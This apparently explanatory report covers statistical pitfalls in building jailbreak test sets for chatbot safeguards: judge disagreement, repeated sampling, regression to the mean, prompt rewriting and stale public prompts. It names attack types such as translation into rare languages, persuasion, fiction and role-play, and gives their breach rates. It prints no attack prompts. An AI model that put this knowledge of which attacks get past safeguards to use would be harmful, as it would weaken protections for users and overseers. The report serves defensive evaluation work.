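| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
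|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Neither the trained classifier nor the language-model judge is consistently stricter. The classifier counts far more breaches than the language-model judge for translation and far fewer for persuasion and fictional scenarios, so no single correction could convert one judge's difficulty ratings into the other's. Part of the disagreement may come from how the procedures chose among several responses to the same request. The researchers did not check the judges against a full set of human labels, so the table doesn't establish which judge is right.

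*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two other automated judges, Granite and the HarmBench judge. Human reviewers read responses from the same small model without knowing the judges' verdicts. They found that 14% of the responses Granite had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench judge had flagged. A test set of the prompts that Granite rated as difficult would consist mostly of false alarms.

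A language model used as a judge can also refuse to give a verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge did so for 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second judge counted 167 of those as breaches. Treating the refusals as safe would have lowered the measured breach rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards and made some of the most difficult prompts look easy.

### Attempts and temperature

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues first tested an attack based on fictional scenarios with one response per request, and it breached Vicuna on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request ran five searches of up to five rounds each and breached Vicuna on 64%. When both attacks had at most five responses per request, the fictional scenarios breached it on 66% of requests and rewriting on 16%. The change also gave the rewriting attack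 fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

The effect of the number of attempts also depends on the judge. When Llama 2 answered each unmodified request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one breach for half of the requests, the trained classifier for 80%, and the keyword rule for all of them. In one researcher's informal reading, about 42% of requests had a breach.

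Temperature can make a prompt more or less difficult without changing the average for the set. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, the average breach rate for one attempt stayed nearly flat at most temperatures. But when each prompt was tried 49 times at each temperature, the share that breached at least once rose with temperature, because prompts that had practically never breached gained a small chance of breaching.

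Repeated attempts at a high temperature also greatly raised the success rate on the 160 prompts from another team's evaluation. That team had reported a 31% success rate on Llama 2 with one response per prompt and no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues measured 83% with 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 2. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original evaluation had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Testers who take difficulty ratings from a published benchmark should therefore check the temperature and number of attempts behind them, because a prompt that fails in a single attempt may succeed within 50.

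## What goes wrong when a test set is tuned to a chosen difficulty

A baseline breach rate near 50% is a good default for saving trials, so the company might want a test set with that rate. It can run a large pool of prompts and keep the ones with suitable breach rates, or it can rewrite prompts until they are as hard as it wants. Both methods can make a safeguard look much better or worse than it is.

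### The case for difficulty targets

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, recommends that red teams first write a test specification that lists the kinds of attack to cover, a minimum number of prompts for each, the scoring rules, and a target distribution of difficulty within each kind. Without targets, a red team learns how hard its prompts are only after running them. Fifty people who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack will cover more kinds than five experts who each spend ten hours on one, but the experts will write harder prompts. Weak attacks alone can't distinguish robust systems from one another, and expert attacks alone may not distinguish weak ones.

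Choosing a target difficulty is easier than producing prompts that meet it. *ExpGuard* (2026), a dataset for testing content filters in specialised fields, rates each prompt by how many of four existing guard models misclassified it. By this measure, 14.37% of its test prompts are hard, compared with 7.59% of its training prompts. But the researchers rated the prompts only after creating them, and had no way to generate prompts of a chosen difficulty.

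Language models can write prompts in bulk, but Stanford AIMS Lab warns that they tend to write typical ones, with few that are very easy or very hard. It suggests comparing the difficulty of 20 to 50 human-written prompts with that of matching machine-written ones. If the correlation is above 0.8, testers can correct for a constant offset in difficulty. If it is low, the machine-written prompts are measuring something else. These are rules of thumb, which the lab illustrates with simulated data.

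### Selecting prompts that work on other models

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) selected prompts by their measured success. They applied eight published attack methods, four that use a single message and four that use a conversation, to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. They ran the resulting prompts on four small open models, called development models, and built one 500-prompt benchmark for single-message attacks and another for conversations. One selection rule kept the prompts that succeeded against the most development models.

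The single-message benchmark breached ten models that weren't used to select its prompts 81.8% of the time on average. Prompts drawn at random from the same pool breached them 53.1% of the time, and the plain HarmBench requests 18.4%. The selection therefore generalized well to new models.

The paper reports that all 13 models in a wider test had breach rates above 60%, but one of its tables gives 7.0% for a version of Llama 3 8B. The model's name suggests that its developers retrained it to block harmful output. If so, prompts that get past almost every ordinary model may rarely get past one with a strong safeguard.

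Harder prompts also did not make the single-message benchmark better at distinguishing models. Among the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, the researchers counted a pair as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' breach rates did not overlap.

| How the researchers selected the 500 prompts | Average breach rate | Pairs separated | Share of the 200 requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
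| At random | 53.1% | 39 | 95% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 | 100% |
| Most development models breached | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% |

The hardest set separated the fewest pairs of models, because most models were close to the ceiling. It also dropped 45 of the 200 requests. In the conversation benchmark, the set with the highest breach rate (78.1%) separated 36 pairs and the random set separated 31, so a harder set does not always separate fewer pairs.

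No study appears to have built red-team sets with different mixes of difficulty, run each with and without a safeguard, and compared the measured effects or the number of trials needed. The prediction that prompts of medium difficulty need fewer trials rests on formulas and simulations.

### Lucky prompts

Suppose the company runs 1,000 prompts five times each without its classifier and keeps those that breach at least three times. Unknown to the testers, every prompt has a true breach probability of 20%. Each prompt has a 5.8% chance of being kept, so about 58 remain. Their observed breach rate is about 62%, but their true rate is still 20%.

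The testers now run the 58 prompts with a useless safeguard and see a breach rate near 20%. If they compare this rate with the earlier 62%, the safeguard appears to stop two thirds of breaches. With five new runs per prompt, the standard error of the new rate is only 2.3 percentage points, so the false result looks conclusive.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is weaker when prompts really differ in difficulty, because more of the selected prompts are then hard and not just lucky. If the breach probabilities follow a Beta distribution with mean m, and testers run each prompt K times, the expected rate in new runs is

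new rate = m + [K × rho / (1 + (K − 1) × rho)] × (observed rate − m)

The fraction in square brackets is 0 when all prompts are equally hard and 1 when every prompt always gives the same result. For an average of 20%, with the same rule of three breaches in five runs, the results are:

| rho | Prompts kept out of 1,000 | Observed rate | Rate in new runs | Breaches a useless safeguard seems to stop |
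|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 62% | 20% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 66% | 36% | 45% |
| 0.33 | 156 | 74% | 58% | 21% |
| 0.74 | 195 | 89% | 84% | 5% |

A stricter rule for admitting prompts helps less than it seems to. *The Great Pretender* proposes admitting a prompt to a test set only after it has succeeded several times in a row, since a single success can be luck. If the company required five breaches in five runs at a rho of one third, it would keep about 28 prompts with an observed breach rate of 100%. In new runs, those prompts would breach 77% of the time, so a useless safeguard would still seem to stop almost a quarter of breaches.

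Testers can avoid this error by using the selection runs only to choose prompts, then running a new baseline on those prompts alongside the protected arm. In the first example, both arms would show about 20%, so the testers would see that the safeguard does nothing and that their selection had not produced harder prompts.

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) found the same error in tests of coding agents. They reanalysed a benchmark that compares agents with and without "skills" (folders of instructions for a task). Each combination of agent and task had at most three runs per condition. They picked the combinations that had succeeded at least 80% of the time without skills. On the runs used for picking, adding skills seemed to lower the success rate by 16.1 points. On held-out runs, the drop was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

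Some of what selection finds is real. When Zhang and Long picked the combinations where skills seemed to do harm, the apparent drop was 56.2 points. On the held-back runs, the drop was 9.9 points, and its interval excluded zero.

They also recommend shuffling the labels that mark which runs had the skills and repeating the whole analysis, which requires no new trials. Shuffling removes any true effect, so any effect that remains is an artefact of the method. A rule for when to load skills improved results by 2.9 points on the original records and by 4.5 points on shuffled ones, so the apparent gain was not evidence that the rule worked. A red team could shuffle the "protected" and "unprotected" labels for each prompt in the same way, as long as it also repeats the selection step.

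Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for a new baseline. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, picking the most likely word each time, and 15 verdicts changed. In another test, 16 verdicts changed when the server handled 64 requests at once, and 4 changed when it handled them one at a time. The new baseline should therefore run under the same server load as the protected arm.

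Regression to the mean can also create a false pattern in the results. If testers sort prompts by their baseline results to see whether a safeguard works better on hard prompts than on easy ones, the prompts that look hardest will improve most even if the safeguard does nothing. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found this pattern between successive versions of language models. Questions with low baseline scores mostly improved, and those with high scores mostly got worse. Regression explained only part of the change, since models also gained in some subjects and lost in others. Testers can avoid the problem by sorting prompts with one set of baseline runs and measuring the safeguard's effect against a second set.

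Measuring a new baseline does not correct the judge's errors. When breaches are rare, most of the prompts a judge flags in a single run can be false alarms. Some will disappear in new runs, but a judge that wrongly flags a certain kind of response will probably do so again. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that several attacks had much lower success rates after a correction for wrongly flagged responses. In one case, the attack that had looked best became the worst. People should therefore read the responses to the selected prompts before adding those prompts to the test set.

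The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark measured its baseline after selecting its prompts. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two systems. In each harm category, they took the 75 prompts that the most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers chose 24 of them. Every selected prompt had therefore drawn unsafe responses from at least 17% of the systems. In the final test on eight systems, the same prompts drew unsafe responses 11% of the time. Luck in the selection may explain part of the drop, but the reviewers' choices and the different set of systems may also have contributed.

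### When rewriting changes the request

Testers can also make a prompt harder by rewriting it. *ExpGuard* suggests adding jailbreak techniques, but these don't always make the prompt harder. Kramár and colleagues tested a monitor for requests to help with cyberattacks. It missed 8.6% of plain harmful requests, 2.4% of those with published jailbreaks added, and 42.5% when a language model rewrote the requests as stories. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these systems had recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or whether the judge had failed to decode the answers.

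Rewriting a prompt can also remove the harm. A request for help attacking a computer network might become a story in which someone attacks a network, and a chatbot that writes the story has given no useful help. A test that counted this as a breach would overstate the prompt's difficulty.

Kramár and colleagues guard against this by judging the response instead of the prompt. They first send the original, plainly worded request to a version of Gemini without safety training to get a sample of a fully harmful answer. They then send the rewritten prompt to the protected system. The attack counts as successful only if the monitor doesn't flag the prompt and an automated judge finds the response at least as harmful as the sample. Because the sample answers the original request, rewording the prompt doesn't change the standard of harm.

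This check prevents false breaches, but it can't show why an attack failed. If the rewriting has made a request harmless, the response will be harmless too, and the test will record a failed attack, just as it would if the safeguard had worked. Enough such prompts lower the baseline attack success rate, which leaves fewer successful attacks for a new safeguard to block. Testers could detect these prompts by also sending them to the model without safety training. If that model gives a harmless answer as well, the prompt has probably lost its harmful request or become too garbled to follow, and it doesn't belong in the test set.

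Both checks require a model without safety training, which developers can usually make but rarely release. Outside testers can instead have people compare each rewritten prompt with its original, but they may not be able to tell whether the target model will still understand the rewritten version.

### From the selected prompts to the target population

Even with a new baseline and intact requests, the measured effect describes only the selected prompts. Suppose the company expects attacks at three levels of difficulty and is comparing two safeguards. For every prompt, one cuts the odds of a breach to a third, and the other halves the probability of a breach.

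| Difficulty | Share of attacks | Breach rate without safeguard | Odds cut to a third | Probability halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 5% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Medium | 20% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Hard | 10% | 90% | 75% | 45% |
| All attacks | 100% | 22.5% | 13.7% | 11.3% |

If the company tests the odds-cutting safeguard on equal numbers of prompts from each level, the breach rate falls by 14.4 points, compared with 8.8 points across all expected attacks. The testers can correct for this by reweighting, which means multiplying the drop at each level by that level's share of attacks and adding the results.

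Selecting by difficulty and reweighting can save trials. With a simple random sample of the expected attacks, the company would need about 297 trials per arm to detect the 8.8-point drop. If it divides the trials between the difficulty levels in the most efficient way, it needs about 134 per arm, of which roughly half are easy prompts, a third medium and the rest hard. This is stratified sampling by difficulty, and it requires reliable estimates of each level's share of the expected attacks. To get them, the company could run a random sample of real attacks from its logs on the unprotected chatbot and sort them with the same rule it used for the test prompts.

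Reweighting can't help if the test set leaves out a difficulty level. A test made only of medium prompts would need just 55 trials per arm, but it would show the same fall in breach rate, from 50% to 25%, for both safeguards in the table. The medium prompts contribute 5 points to the overall drop. If the safeguard never makes a breach more likely, the easy prompts could add anything from 0 to 3.5 points and the hard ones anything from 0 to 9, so the population effect is between 5 and 17.5 points. To narrow that range, testers have to assume how the effect changes with difficulty, and they can't check that assumption with medium prompts alone.

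Weighting by difficulty also gives the wrong answer if the safeguard's effect depends on something else that the selection has changed, such as the mix of attack types. Suppose every medium prompt breaches 50% of the time without a safeguard, and the safeguard blocks all role-play attacks and no others. If role-play makes up 80% of the selected medium prompts but only 20% of the medium attacks that users send, the measured breach rate at that level falls by 40 points, while the true fall is 10 points. The estimate is four times too large even though the difficulty weights are correct. Testers also need to weight by attack type, which takes more prompts because the set must include every combination of type and difficulty.

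Reports can leave the mix of test cases unclear even without deliberate tuning. Nguyen and colleagues found an average success rate of 26.8% for eight attacks under their language-model judge, and 24.7% when they included the plain requests. They conclude that anyone publishing an average must state which cases it covers.

Testers can raise the baseline breach rate by choosing a weaker system instead of harder prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna, which is easily breached, as their main target because some of their statistics would be undefined on a model that is almost never breached. That was reasonable for studying whether safeguards fail together, but reweighting the prompts cannot convert an effect measured on Vicuna into an estimate of the effect on a more robust chatbot.

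### Prompts chosen against one safeguard

The company may test a replacement classifier on the prompts that got past its current one, which favours the replacement. Suppose 1,000 prompts all breach the unprotected chatbot, and each classifier independently blocks half of them. The 500 prompts that get past the old classifier have a breach rate of 100% with it and 50% with the new one, although the classifiers are equally good. If the company had instead collected the prompts that got past the new classifier, these rates would be reversed.

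A test set made of the prompts that get past either of the two classifiers compares those two fairly. There are 750 such prompts, and each classifier lets 500 of them through. But a third classifier of the same quality would let through only 375 and seem better than both. The simplest solution is to select prompts by their results on the unprotected chatbot, before any candidate safeguard is involved.

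This bias predates jailbreak testing. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to filter easy questions out of four reading and reasoning benchmarks. On one benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but no model scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

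The filtered sets were harder for every model, but the models' ranking depended on the filter. Scores fell most for models built on the same base model as the filter. The filtered sets also contained a larger share of questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on. A red team that keeps only the prompts a safeguard fails to block could similarly end up with many borderline requests that people would not agree are harmful.

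Spreading the selection over several models seems to reduce the bias. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues removed both Llama models from the four development models and rebuilt the benchmark. The breach rates of two other Llama models changed by 0.2 and 1.4 points. A similar test with Gemma models gave changes of 1.6 and 0.6 points. These tests covered only relatives of the development models, so the development models themselves may still be at a disadvantage.

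Maple and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by separating tuning from testing. They chose each attack's settings on about 15 prompts outside the benchmark, using three models they intended to leave out of the final test. They tested one of the three, a version of Qwen 2.5, anyway, and a closely matching version had also helped write the prompts for one attack. The researchers say their results may exaggerate how vulnerable the tested version is to attack.

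### Published prompts go stale

A prompt's measured difficulty can also become outdated. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, so a published prompt that breaches half the time this year may never breach next year. This can especially distort the measured effect of refusal training. Suppose half of the company's 200 prompts are public and the training data includes them. Before training, both halves breach 40% of the time. Afterwards, the public prompts never breach and the private ones breach 20% of the time. The test shows a fall from 40% to 10%, but the rate on prompts the model hasn't seen falls only to 20%. Reporting the two halves separately reveals the difference.

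MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private for this reason, among others. The 264 requests underlying those prompts come from a public practice set, and Maple and colleagues plan to draw future requests from a private set. They also note that developers may train systems to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, which would improve scores without making the systems better at recognising harmful requests.

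Another approach is to replace the prompts regularly. Zhang and colleagues designed their method so that testers can rerun it with new attacks and models. They built a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the first, and the two benchmarks ranked ten models in nearly the same order, with 4 of the 45 pairs of models reversed.

Two test sets can produce similar rankings and still differ in difficulty, so breach rates from different editions are not directly comparable. The average gap between plain and attacked prompts was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution against reading the drop as an improvement in safety, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. A developer replacing its test set should first run the old and new prompts on the same version of the chatbot, with and without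 the safeguard.
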